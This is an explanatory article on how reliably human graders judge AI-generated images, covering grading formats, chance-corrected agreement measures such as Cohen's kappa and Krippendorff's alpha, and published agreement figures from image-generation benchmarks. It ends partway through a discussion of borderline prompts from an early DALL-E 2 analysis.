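# How reliably people grade AI-generated images, and what this means for benchmarks and forecasts

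## What it means to grade a generated image, and how agreement is measured

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. The image does not always match the prompt, so a person, called a grader (or a rater or annotator in some research papers), has to look at it and decide whether it does. Researchers combine many grades into benchmark scores, which compare models on a fixed set of prompts. People who bet on or forecast the progress of image models also need grades to settle who was right.

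A grader judges an image against a criterion, the stated condition it must meet to count as correct. The criterion is separate from the prompt given to the model, and one prompt can have several criteria. For the prompt "a red cup to the left of two green books", one criterion is that the image must show every object, colour, number and position in the prompt. A stricter criterion also requires that there be no other objects alongside them, so an image that meets the first criterion can still fail this one.

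### Prompt alignment and image quality

Suppose a model returns two images for the prompt about the cup and the books. One looks like a sharp photograph, but it shows the red cup to the left of three green books instead of two. The other correctly shows the red cup to the left of two green books, but the picture is smeared and the cup's handle melts into the table.

Prompt alignment is how fully an image shows what the prompt asked for, and image quality is how good or real it looks. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) separates alignment from fidelity, which it defines as how much an image looks like a real photo. Other researchers divide quality into more parts. The graders in *Alchemist* (2025) judged relevance to the text, aesthetic quality, complexity and fidelity, which there meant freedom from defects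 and distortions. Because "fidelity" means different things in different papers, readers have to check the instructions that graders received.

Some studies rate visual quality and prompt alignment on a single scale. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) had graders rate "overall quality" from 1 to 5, defined as visual quality together with alignment. A 5 requires a sharp, well-composed picture that matches the prompt in all key aspects. Grades below 5 are hard to interpret, because a wrong number of books and a melted handle can both lower them. Such a scale is acceptable for learning which images people like, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can produce the right number of objects. *DynEval* (2026), an automatic scoring system, assesses alignment and quality together because images with equally correct content can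 still differ a great deal in how they look.

Graders cannot always judge what an image shows separately from how good it looks. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States rated how well generated images represented their communities. In early trials, they could not rate representation consistently when the image quality was poor, so the researchers replaced the separate ratings with a single overall one. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) kept the judgments separate by giving graders a checklist of visual details to verify and telling them to ignore stylistic preferences when judging alignment.

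### Four ways of asking

The simplest format is a yes/no question about whether an image satisfies the whole prompt. In *Image Diffusion Preview with Consistency Solver* (2025), 20 volunteers each worked through 100 prompts. For each prompt, they judged images one at a time and stopped at the first that satisfied it. In the example of the cup and the books, the sharp image gets a no and the smeared one a yes. Yes/no grades are easy to count, but they don't show how close a failed image came to satisfying the prompt, so three books instead of two gets the same "no" as an empty table.

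A Likert scale is a graded answer scale, usually from 1 to 5. *SANEval* (2026) asked graders to what extent an image met the conditions in its prompt, from 1 (Poor) to 5 (Perfect). The smeared image should get a 5 here, since only the conditions count. The sharp one might get a 4, because only one detail is wrong, or a 2, because the number of books was the one difficult thing in the prompt. Graders need clear labels and instructions to choose between these scores, because the numbers alone don't define how much an error counts. Anyone who later wants to convert the scores to "correct" or "incorrect" must also choose a cut-off.

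In the third format, the grader sees two images and chooses between them. DynT2I-Eval offered "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie", and asked separately about alignment, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality. The smeared image wins on alignment, but the sharp one probably wins on the other two. Alchemist had three trained professionals compare each pair of images and took the majority vote. As Otani and colleagues point out, comparing is usually easier than scoring, but the result is relative. An image can win just because the other is worse, even if both fail the criterion. Results from different years are also nearly impossible to compare, because the competing images change.

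Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation, most of them published between 2017 and 2022, and found that 20 reported any human evaluation. Ten of those had graders pick the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a Likert scale. Most of these evaluations can therefore show only which model people preferred, not what any one model was able to do.

The fourth format breaks the prompt into parts and asks one question about each. For the cup and the books the questions could be:

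- Is there a cup?
- Is the cup red?
- Are there exactly two books?
- Are the books green?
- Is the cup to the left of the books?

The sharp image gets four yeses and a no, and the no shows where the model failed. *NegT2IBench* (2026) collected grades in this form for 600 images, with three labels per image, from a pool of 36 people. They answered one yes/no question per object and per statement, and an image passed only if every element received the correct answer. Because the benchmark tests negation, the correct answer is sometimes no, as it is for "Is there a saucer?" when the prompt ends "with no saucer". The format's weakness is that graders check only what the questions cover, so if the question writer forgot the position of the cup, no grader will check it.

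Some studies also use more than one format. In *TerraVis* (2026), graders first said whether an image visibly violated how the world works, then rated its consistency from 1 to 5, with an "N/A" option where the question did not apply. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected grades on the same prompts in four formats: a Likert scale, a rating for each word of the prompt, one question per element, and a choice between two images. Conclusions from one format did not always hold in another.

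### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often graders gave the same grade to the same image in the grades already collected. Reliability is how far the results would stay the same if the images were graded again, by other graders or on another day. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) explains why agreement is evidence of reliability. If people independently judge the same material and reach the same answers, a different group would probably have reached them too, and the answers reflect the material more than the people.

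The inference holds only if the graders were independent. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists practices that undermine independence: choosing graders who know each other well or have a stake in the outcome, training them in undocumented ways, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. These practices raise the measured agreement without making the instructions any clearer. *KnowVis* (2026) followed the recommended order. Three graders rated each image without seeing one another's scores, and the researchers measured agreement on those ratings before any review of the disputed ones. The graders had also trained on common boundary cases and passed a qualification test against reference answers. The agreement figure therefore applies to people with similar preparation, and there is little basis for applying it to members of the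 public who have had none.

Validity is how far the grades measure the capability they are meant to measure. Grades can be reliable without being valid. Wiles and colleagues mention the prompt "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" as one that is hard to judge without knowing Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Five graders who have never heard of it might all pass a picture of a bottle with a made-up label. They would agree perfectly, and five more people like them would give the same grade, but all ten would be wrong about whether the model can draw Irn-Bru. Style raises a milder form of the problem. According to *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), graders without an art background may struggle to tell whether an image matches a target style even with reference pictures beside it, since the match can depend on brush strokes or colour intensity.

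Even when graders are right about every image, the conclusion drawn from their grades can be wrong. If a benchmark for counting contains only prompts with one to four objects, people will agree easily and correctly on which images pass. Those grades still don't show that the model can count in general, because no prompt asked for more than four objects. Wiles and colleagues built their prompt set around finer sub-skills partly to avoid testing only the easy part of a skill.

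A third way to lose validity is to grade the wrong thing. Community Scorers separates the definition of a concept from the procedure that measures it, and its work with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments illustrates the difference. A checker who looks only at equipment would fail an image in which a digital Brailler, a machine for typing braille, is badly drawn. The community's representative would rate the same image highly if it respectfully showed a blind pupil working hands-on with the device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom. Both grades are reasonable answers to different questions, but the equipment checkers' grades would not measure good representation even if the checkers all agreed.

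The clearest measured evidence that a grader can be consistent but inaccurate comes from GenEval, an older benchmark that grades images with a fixed object detector. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5, a newer AI model, to recheck 227 images that the detector had failed, for prompts as simple as "Five cars on the street". GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7 percent) met the requirements. This suggests that most of these failures were grading errors, but it does not give GenEval's overall error rate, because the second check came from another model and covered only the failures.

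Krippendorff calls agreement with a trusted standard "accuracy" and regards it as the strongest evidence of reliability, but he notes that such standards are rarely available. Generated images usually have no answer key beyond the judgments of careful people, so researchers rely heavily on agreement between graders. Unreliable grades make valid conclusions less likely, but reliability does not guarantee that conclusions are valid.

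### Correcting for chance: Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of images on which two graders give the same grade. Its trouble is that some matches would occur anyway. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two coins flipped at the same time, which "agree" in about half of all flips. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

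kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the graders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader passes an image. Suppose two graders judge 100 images. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on 10, with each grader passing five of those 10. Observed agreement is (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90, and each grader passes 90 images in total. If each had passed 90% of images at random, they would both pass an image with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

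The same two graders then judge a harder set of 100 images. They both pass 45, both fail 45, and again disagree on 10, split evenly. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but each grader now passes half the images, so chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
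| 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 89 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.05 |

Read from top to bottom, the table shows a fixed benchmark as models improve. More images pass, and the graders still agree on nine images out of ten, but that agreement means less and less. In the last row, each grader accepted every image the other rejected.

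The effect is just as large in real data. Kowalska and colleagues used grades from two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53. Nearly all the dogs passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equal, keeping the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about how much it counts against the measure. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* says it undermines the assumption that kappa rises when agreement does. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports an objection by the statistician Gwet to the chance term, which is calculated from all the grades. If a grader passes 90 plainly correct images, the formula treats that pass rate as a rate of guessing, even though the grader wasn't guessing.

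The objection is reasonable, but the low kappa is still informative. In the case with a kappa of 0.44, at least one grader rejected 15 images, and both rejected only 5 of them. This matters little for estimating the model's pass rate, since both graders passed 90 percent of the images, but it makes it hard to tell which images failed. Measuring agreement separately for passes and failures shows the problem. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared passes, divided by the sum of twice the shared passes and the number of disagreements. Negative agreement is the same calculation for failures. In this case, positive agreement is 0.94 and negative agreement is 0.50, while in the balanced case both are 0.90.

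An adjusted version of kappa ignores how common passes are. It equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it is 0.80 for every row of the table and hides the difference at issue. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such figures alongside kappa, not instead of it. They also warn against the verbal labels often attached to kappa, and call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. Their kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

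### Many graders, missing grades and ordered scales: Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa in its basic form takes two graders who have both judged every image, and treats all disagreements as equal. Image studies often have three or more graders, gaps in the data and a five-point scale. Variants of kappa cover some of these needs: Fleiss' kappa takes more than two graders, and weighted kappa takes ordered grades. Krippendorff's alpha covers all of them with one formula, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds on disagreement:

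alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how far apart two grades of the same image are, on average. The expected disagreement is the same average for pairs drawn at random from all the grades for all the images. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two people sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six, so the observed disagreement is 40 percent. Their pooled grades are fourteen 0s and six 1s, and random pairs from that pool would differ 44 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 0.095, barely above zero.

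Since every grade goes into one pool, the number of graders and who gave each grade don't matter. Missing grades aren't a problem either. An image with three grades contributes all three, and an image with only one drops out because there is no other grade to pair it with. Grades are often missing because a grader skips an image, answers "Unsure", or picks an option such as TerraVis's "N/A".

For ordered scales, alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. The nominal version treats grades as names, so 4 against 5 counts the same as 1 against 5. The interval version treats them as numbers with equal steps and squares the difference, so the first pair counts 1 and the second 16. The ordinal version uses only the order of the grades and how often graders used each. The choice of version can change the conclusion about a data set. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated the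 tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with 159 of the 200 possible ratings present. The ordinal alpha was 0.76, but the nominal alpha was only 0.48 because most of the disagreements were one step wide. An alpha for a Likert scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it is. SANEval reports both the ordinal and the nominal figure.

Hayes and Krippendorff also criticize Cohen's kappa because it can rise when one grader is systematically more lenient than the other, which should count against reliability. Suppose the 100 images still have 85 shared passes and 5 shared failures, but all ten disagreements run the same way, so that the first grader passes 95 images and the second 85. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, because two graders with different pass rates have a lower chance agreement. Alpha is 0.45 in both cases.

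Any such coefficient is an estimate from a sample. By resampling the newspaper ratings, the two researchers put the true alpha between 0.71 and 0.81 with 95 percent confidence. The chance that these ratings fell short of a project's minimum alpha was about 95 percent if the minimum was 0.80 and about 1 percent if it was 0.70. They think it matters far more whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable for the grades' intended use than whether agreement beats chance, which is a low bar.

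### Other images, other days, whole models

Agreement depends on the images being graded as well as on the graders. *LogiStory* (2026), a study of models that illustrate stories over several pictures, had 30 people rate the output of eight methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60. Recalculated for four methods whose outputs looked less alike, alpha rose to 0.86. *LogiStory* presents this as further evidence of reliability. Since the ratings themselves had not changed, it is at least as much evidence that easy comparisons produce high coefficients. The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), two people answered a very plain question, whether a target object appeared in an image, and reached a kappa of 0.86.

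All the figures so far compare one grader with another. Researchers can also check whether a single grader gives the same item the same grade twice, which Krippendorff calls stability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) mixed three repeated items into the work of each of its three graders, and eight of the nine repeats got the same label both times. Nine repeats are far too few to establish a reliable rate, and repeating an item within one study is an easier test than repeating it months later, when the grader has forgotten the image.

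A grader's stability is weaker evidence than agreement between graders, because a person can misread the criterion consistently. Agreement tests for both faults, since graders who waver will also fail to match each other. The Community Scorers project could check only stability, because it deliberately gave each community a single rater with the authority to speak for it. The researchers had one of these raters do additional ratings, whose results they describe as reasonably coherent with some randomness. This supports the claim that the rater had a settled view, but doesn't show whether another member of the community would have shared it. The project tried to secure that shared view beforehand through consultation.

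Finally, graders may agree about images but disagree about how models compare, or the reverse. Suppose two graders judge 100 images from each of two models. The strict grader passes 60 images from the first model and 40 from the second. The lenient grader passes all of these and 20 more from each model, for totals of 80 and 60. They disagree on 40 of the 200 images and their kappa is 0.60, but both put the first model ahead by 20 points because the lenient grader passes the same number of extra images from each model.

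Suppose two graders each judge 100 images from each of two models that are nearly level. The first grader passes 82 images from model A and 80 from model B. The second fails three of those 82 and passes two more from model B, for totals of 79 and 82. The graders agree on 195 of the 200 images, with a kappa of 0.92, but the first ranks model A higher and the second ranks model B higher.

If a benchmark reports only one of these levels, readers can't judge the other. SANEval reports both average scores for each model and image-by-image correlations with human ratings, which are as low as 0.24 for number and 0.21 for shape. Wiles and colleagues treat the ordering of models as a separate task and use a statistical test to decide whether a gap between two models is real. On one of their two prompt sets, SDXL had the highest average in all three formats that score images one at a time, but the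 test found no reliable difference between it and another model, Muse. A forecast about which model will lead needs agreement on the ordering, while a bet on whether a particular image shows a red cup to the left of two green books needs agreement on that image, which a high average over thousands of other images can't establish.

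## How far graders have agreed in practice

Early papers on text-to-image models rarely showed how far their graders had agreed. Of the 20 papers with human evaluation in Otani and colleagues' survey, none reported kappa, alpha or any other measure of agreement, and only four gave the number of grades per image. Without that number, a reader who sees 1,000 grades can't tell whether five people graded each of 200 images or one person graded each of 1,000 images. Nobody could have measured agreement if each image had only one grade.

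The papers often left out other basic details too. Of the 20 papers, 18 gave the number of images, but only 11 gave the number of graders, five the instructions, three the pay and two the requirements graders had to meet. Otani and colleagues then ran their own study to see how much graders would agree under a documented procedure. The study's image models date from 2022 or earlier, so its scores don't show how well current systems perform, but its findings about graders are probably less outdated.

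### Vague and precise labels

The researchers hired graders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their pilot used 200 images with captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Half were the real photographs, and Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, generated the other half from captions. Graders rated each image from 1 to 5 for alignment with its caption and fidelity, meaning how much it looked like a real photo. Each grader could rate at most 40 images, so that a few fast workers would not supply most of the ratings.

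The pilot compared two versions of the questions. The first used the usual labels of a five-point scale. The second described more exactly how much of the caption the image had to match, and it replaced a general question about quality with one about whether the image looked AI-generated or real. Alpha for alignment was 0.07 with the first version and 0.26 with the second. Alpha for fidelity was 0.18 with the first and 0.39 with the second.

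An alpha of 0.07 means the graders' disagreement was 93 percent of what random pairs of grades would have shown. Precise labels reduced this to 74 percent, a real improvement, but most of the disagreement remained. The fidelity result is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the question as well as the labels. They also gave no margin of error for these figures.

Precise instructions decide in advance how much an error should count, as two examples from the main study's instructions show. In one, the image contained everything in its caption, except that the cat was not sitting on top of the keyboard, and graders were to choose "Has a few minor discrepancies". In the other, an image of a man on a bike with a friend riding behind him counted as an exact match despite some irregular shapes and textures. Such rules raise agreement partly because graders no longer have to judge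 how serious these errors are. Someone who regards a wrong position as a serious failure would have to write a different rule.

### Who the graders are

Otani and colleagues also gave the precise version of the task to four pools of graders, each screened differently, on the same day. All graders had to be adults and agree to see possibly offensive content. "Experience" in the table below means at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. The skills test had three simple questions, and "Masters" is a status that Amazon gives to workers it considers good. The grades in the table are averages on the scale from 1 to 5.

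| Further requirements | Alpha, alignment | Alpha, fidelity | Median seconds per task | Alignment, generated images | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.10 | 0.11 | 12 | 4.63 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, English-speaking country | 0.26 | 0.39 | 16 | 4.18 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, English-speaking country, skills test | 0.40 | 0.37 | 20 | 4.23 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
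| Masters status | 0.44 | 0.53 | 25 | 4.18 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Alignment agreement rose from 0.10 in the least screened pool to 0.44 among the Masters, while the average fidelity grade for the generated images fell from 3.81 to 2.65. If the pools had differed only in random carelessness, balanced in both directions, the averages would have stayed about the same. With a cut-off of 3 for "looks real", the average Stable Diffusion image would have passed in the least screened pool and failed among the Masters.

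The real photographs help show which pool graded better, because they are known to be real. The least screened graders gave them the highest fidelity grades but also graded the generated images generously, so the gap between the two kinds of image was only 0.97 points, compared with 1.93 among the Masters. The Masters were therefore better at telling photographs from generated images, not just harsher overall. The researchers also point out that the short time per task in the least screened pool suggests inattention.

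That pool's alpha was low partly because its grades were bunched together. Its average alignment grade was 4.63 for the generated images and 4.94 for the real photographs. Bunching lowers alpha in the same way that having nearly all the images pass lowers kappa.

The average alignment grade for the generated images dropped when the researchers added the location requirement, then stayed between 4.18 and 4.23 in the three stricter pools, while alpha kept rising from 0.26 to 0.44. A stable average across several groups of graders is therefore weak evidence that the graders agree about individual images.

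Screening graders with the skills test shrank the pool so much that collecting the grades took far longer. The researchers chose the Masters for their main study because this pool had the highest agreement without lengthening the work. However, Amazon's criteria for Masters status are unclear, and no other platform offers it.

### Easier and harder prompts

In the main study, three graders rated each image from four models: LAFITE, GLIDE, CogView2 and Stable Diffusion. Alpha was 0.48 for alignment and 0.41 for fidelity on 1,000 COCO captions, which describe ordinary photographs. It was only 0.19 for alignment and 0.13 for fidelity on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts with long descriptions, rare words and misspellings. On PartiPrompts, which has 1,337 usable prompts, it was 0.40 for alignment and 0.21 for fidelity.

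Otani and colleagues suggest that DrawBench was harder to grade. Models often failed badly on its prompts, and graders had trouble judging how well a badly flawed image matched a complicated prompt. Graders still spent a median of only 14 seconds on each DrawBench image, compared with 18 for COCO.

The mix of images is another possible explanation. Graders of the COCO set also saw the 1,000 real photographs, which got an average fidelity grade of 4.49, compared with 3.09 for the best model. Adding images that are plainly better than the rest widens the spread of grades, which raises alpha even if people are no better at judging the generated images. The other two sets had no photographs, which may explain much of their lower fidelity agreement. The lack of photographs can't explain the whole drop in alignment, because PartiPrompts used the same four models without photographs and still reached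 0.40. The difficulty of the prompts is therefore still a likely cause of the 0.19.

Despite this low figure, averaging 600 grades per model was enough to find a clear winner on DrawBench. Stable Diffusion averaged 3.99 for alignment, a statistically significant lead over the other models. Their averages of 3.41, 3.35 and 3.29 were too close to tell apart.

### Strict graders and split opinions

Some of the disagreement came from graders who were generally strict or lenient. When Otani and colleagues averaged each grader's scores, a noticeable number had very high or very low averages. A grader with a low average may have received worse images, so the researchers adjusted each grade by the average grade for the same image. Most of the extreme averages then moved towards the middle, but a few remained unusually high or low, particularly for alignment.

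The researchers concluded that the bias was not severe, citing their "high" alpha values, but this is too generous. With three grades per image, each person's own grade makes up a third of the average used to correct it, so the adjustment makes every grader look more typical than they are. The alphas of 0.41 and 0.48 are high compared with the pilot, or with the 0.14 that the researchers quote from a study of how coherent people find machine-written stories, but they are well below both minimums, 0.70 and 0.80, that Hayes and Krippendorff used in their newspaper example.

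In a smaller experiment, researchers examined how individual grades were distributed around the average. They chose 13 captions on which three pilot graders had given diverse answers, and collected 60 grades for each real photograph and each Stable Diffusion image. The grades for some images formed several peaks. If one group thinks such an image nearly matches its caption and another thinks it mostly fails, an average of 3 may describe almost nobody's opinion.

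The researchers then drew small random samples from the 60 grades to imitate a study with fewer graders. In these samples, the generated images occasionally beat the real photographs for alignment, although the full set of grades favoured the photographs. The captions were chosen because people disagreed about them, so the experiment overstates how often this would happen with ordinary images. It still shows that when only a few people grade the images, the overall result can depend on who they are.

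### The same person six months later

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) adds a comparison that the older study lacked. One community's grader rated a subset of images again six months after the first round, and the two rounds had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This version of kappa squares the distance between two grades, as the interval version of alpha does, so the squared differences between the rounds were 46 percent of what chance would produce.

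Most of the changed grades moved by a single point. The researchers attribute the changes to the grader getting better at spotting flaws, not to random noise. In several cases they examined, the grader lowered a grade after noticing something missed in the first round, such as a blindfold, an implausible guide dog or a cane that made no sense in the scene. The second round was also shorter, so the grader may have paid more attention to each image.

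That explanation is plausible for those cases, but they are selected examples, and at least one grade went up. If grading had become stricter in general, grades should have fallen overall, but the researchers describe the distributions in the two rounds as broadly similar. Whether or not they are right about the sharper eye, the grade depended partly on when the person gave it. If they are right, the earlier grades were less careful.

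This grader had spent three months consulting community members about good representation before rating any images, so a lack of preparation is unlikely to be the cause. The grader had to make one overall judgement of representation, which leaves more room for a change of mind than judging whether a cup is red.

### Leaving out the grader who disagrees

The reported agreement also depends on whose grades the researchers keep. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models fall back on stereotypes when a prompt doesn't specify details such as a person's gender or race. Student volunteers from the researchers' own group rated 300 images from 0 to 5 for how strongly each showed a given stereotype. Thirteen completed the task, and the published results use the ratings from twelve of them.

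The researchers had decided in advance to exclude any grader whose scores had an average correlation below 0.40 with those of the others. One grader averaged 0.27 and 0.30 in the two rounds, while everyone else was above 0.50. Without that grader, the average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.65, and the ordinal alpha was 0.57.

Leaving out one grader raised the average correlation by about 0.06, based on the published averages. The twelve remaining graders form 66 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.65. Including the thirteenth would have added 12 pairs averaging about 0.29, lowering the overall average to about 0.59. Alpha would probably have been lower too, but the published averages aren't enough to estimate by how much.

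Dai and colleagues set the threshold for excluding graders beforehand and reported the exclusion. The same person was far from the rest in both rounds, so a single bad day is an unlikely explanation. But the rule selects graders for agreeing with each other, and the resulting figure then measures how much they agree. A stricter threshold would have produced a higher figure even with the same images, instructions and judgements.

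Low agreement also doesn't show whether a grader was careless or was careful but saw the images differently. Repeated images, time records or a few items with obvious answers would help to tell the two apart. This matters especially for stereotypes, which people from different backgrounds may reasonably recognise in different images, and these graders all came from one research group. The alpha of 0.57 is for the graders who passed the filter, so a new study that recruited from the same group without a filter should expect a somewhat lower alpha.

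Otani and colleagues suggested improving quality by filtering graders by agreement after the fact. Removing the person who agrees least is almost certain to raise agreement somewhat. Their own screening is better evidence, because it chose people by experience, location, a test or Amazon's status before anyone had seen how well their grades matched. The rise in agreement from 0.10 to 0.44 was therefore not guaranteed.

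### Reporting since 2023

Otani and colleagues published a template for reporting human evaluation along with their results. It covers the number of prompts, graders and grades per image; the scale and criteria; the platform; the requirements and pay for graders; the interface and instructions; and the agreement between graders. Filling it in after a study takes little work, and most of it would fit into a short table.

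Some researchers still don't report how far their graders agreed. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce long passages of text in images such as menus, receipts and newspaper pages. It documents its prompts in detail, including the total number of target characters (407,918). Ten people took part in a human evaluation of its automatic scores, but the paper states that it does not report how far they agreed with one another or with the automatic judge. It cites the 2023 study as an example of a controlled protocol. Disclosing the omission is better than silence, but readers still can't tell how strongly the human evaluation supports the automatic scores.

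Reporting has improved elsewhere. SANEval, LogiStory and *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* all give agreement figures, and IMPLICIT-Bench also breaks its figures down by type of stereotype. None of the 20 older papers did even the minimum. These recent examples are not a systematic survey, so they can't show what share of papers now report agreement, only that a paper can still leave it out.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

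It is tempting to line up the published figures and look for the best-run study.

| Study | What people judged | Graders | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues, COCO | Alignment, 1 to 5 | Screened online workers | Alpha | 0.48 |
| Otani and colleagues, DrawBench | Alignment, 1 to 5 | Screened online workers | Alpha | 0.19 |
| Dai and colleagues | Strength of a stereotype, 0 to 5 | Twelve student volunteers, after one exclusion | Ordinal alpha | 0.57 |
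| Community Scorers | Representation of a community, 1 to 5 | One person, six months apart | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.54 |
| LogiStory | Aesthetic appeal | 30 people | Alpha | 0.60 |
| *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* | Whether an object appears, yes or no | Two people | Kappa | 0.86 |
| *UltraText Bench* | Automatic scores for text in images | Ten people | None reported | – |

The rows differ in nearly everything that affects agreement. The 0.54 measures a person's agreement with themselves, while the 0.57 measures agreement among twelve people. The images differ too. Dai and colleagues showed graders one image from a prompt asking for the stereotype, one from a prompt asking for its opposite and one from a neutral prompt. These contrasts spread the grades out, which tends to raise alpha.

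The statistics can differ widely even when calculated from the same grades. Suppose one grader gives 100 images grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 25 images at each grade, and another always gives exactly one point less. Their correlation is 1, because they put the images in the same order with the same spacing. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71, and alpha in its interval version is 0.67. Ordinary kappa is −0.23, because the two never give the same grade. A threshold based on correlation, like the rule in IMPLICIT-Bench, would therefore never catch a grader who was consistently too strict.

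Comparisons within a single study are safer, because more of the conditions stay the same. In the 2023 pilot, agreement on alignment rose when the labels became more precise and when the graders were more carefully chosen. In the main study, agreement was much lower for difficult prompts than for descriptions of ordinary scenes. In IMPLICIT-Bench, alpha was 0.65 for stereotypes about gender and 0.60 for race, traits that people can often read directly from a picture. It was 0.42 for socioeconomic status, but that figure rests on only six cases.

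In these results, people agree more when they are paying attention and when the question leaves them less to interpret. The yes/no question about a single object fits this pattern, though its 0.86 comes from a different study with only two graders. All the table's results for graded scales are below 0.70, despite screening in one study, an exclusion in another and months of preparation in a third. A published figure is therefore a poor substitute for measuring agreement on the images, criterion and graders that a new evaluation will use.

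## Why graders disagree about borderline images

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking the third book in a picture. A borderline image is one that can divide graders even when they look carefully and know the criterion. Researchers have to work out the cause of a disagreement before they choose a remedy.

Graders often disagree when a question requires interpretation. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* tests whether models draw things that a prompt mentions but doesn't ask for, such as the tiger in "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". Two graders independently labelled each of 2,841 images, and for 588 of them (20.7 percent) their labels didn't overlap. They mostly agreed on whether the thing appeared, but agreed less on whether its form suited the prompt (kappa = 0.52). They disagreed on 10 percent of the images when the prompt ruled something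 out, as in "no horse anywhere in the scene", and on 32 percent when it described what someone was thinking or imagining.

Six causes can produce such disagreements, and they call for different remedies.

| Source of disagreement | Would more graders remove it? | Would a clearer criterion? | Would better-informed graders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | Mostly, if the slips are independent | Slightly | No |
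| Vague words | No | Mostly | No |
| Prompts with two readings | No | Yes | Only if they know what the writer meant |
| Partial success | No | Mostly | No |
| Missing knowledge | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Different strictness | No, but they steady the average | Mostly | No |

### Fourteen prompts and their hard rulings

An early test of DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI released in 2022, shows several of these causes. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 prompts to probe suspected weaknesses, generated ten images for each and graded the results themselves. Five of the prompts produced at least one image that fully satisfied the request, but none produced ten. Later models have long surpassed DALL-E 2, but the test is still useful because the researchers explained their grades, so readers can see where another grader might have disagreed.

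The paper doesn't list the five successful prompts. Its comments describe three clear successes: a flowered basketball in front of a similar blue one, an elephant partly hidden by a tree, and a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour without umbrellas. Eight prompts clearly failed, so the other two successes must have come from the three remaining cases, which are doubtful.

One prompt was "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." One image showed seven pieces, but it seemed impossible that they all came from a single pear. Another showed a single pear, but cut into eight pieces.

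For the prompt "Wild turkeys in a garden seen from inside the house through a screen door", two images showed a screen or something similar, and in the other eight the turkeys seemed to be behind glass. No image made clear that the viewer was looking through a door rather than a window. The two best images were consistent with the prompt but didn't show everything in it.

The third doubtful prompt was for a tomato on top of a pumpkin, with a fork sticking into the pumpkin. Only two images contained both the tomato and the pumpkin, and in one of them the fork was "perhaps" in the right place.

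A strict grader who rejected all three cases would report success on 3 of the 14 prompts (21 percent), while a generous one who accepted them all would report 6 (43 percent).

The prompt "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter" could have caused similar trouble. "Quarter-sized" can mean the size of an American 25-cent coin or a quarter of the usual size. Most of the pizzas were small but larger than a coin, and Marcus and colleagues allowed that they might be a quarter of the normal diameter. However, a pizza with a quarter of the diameter has only a sixteenth of the area. The researchers didn't have to choose between these readings, because no image contained a coin as large as a pizza, which the prompt required under all of them.

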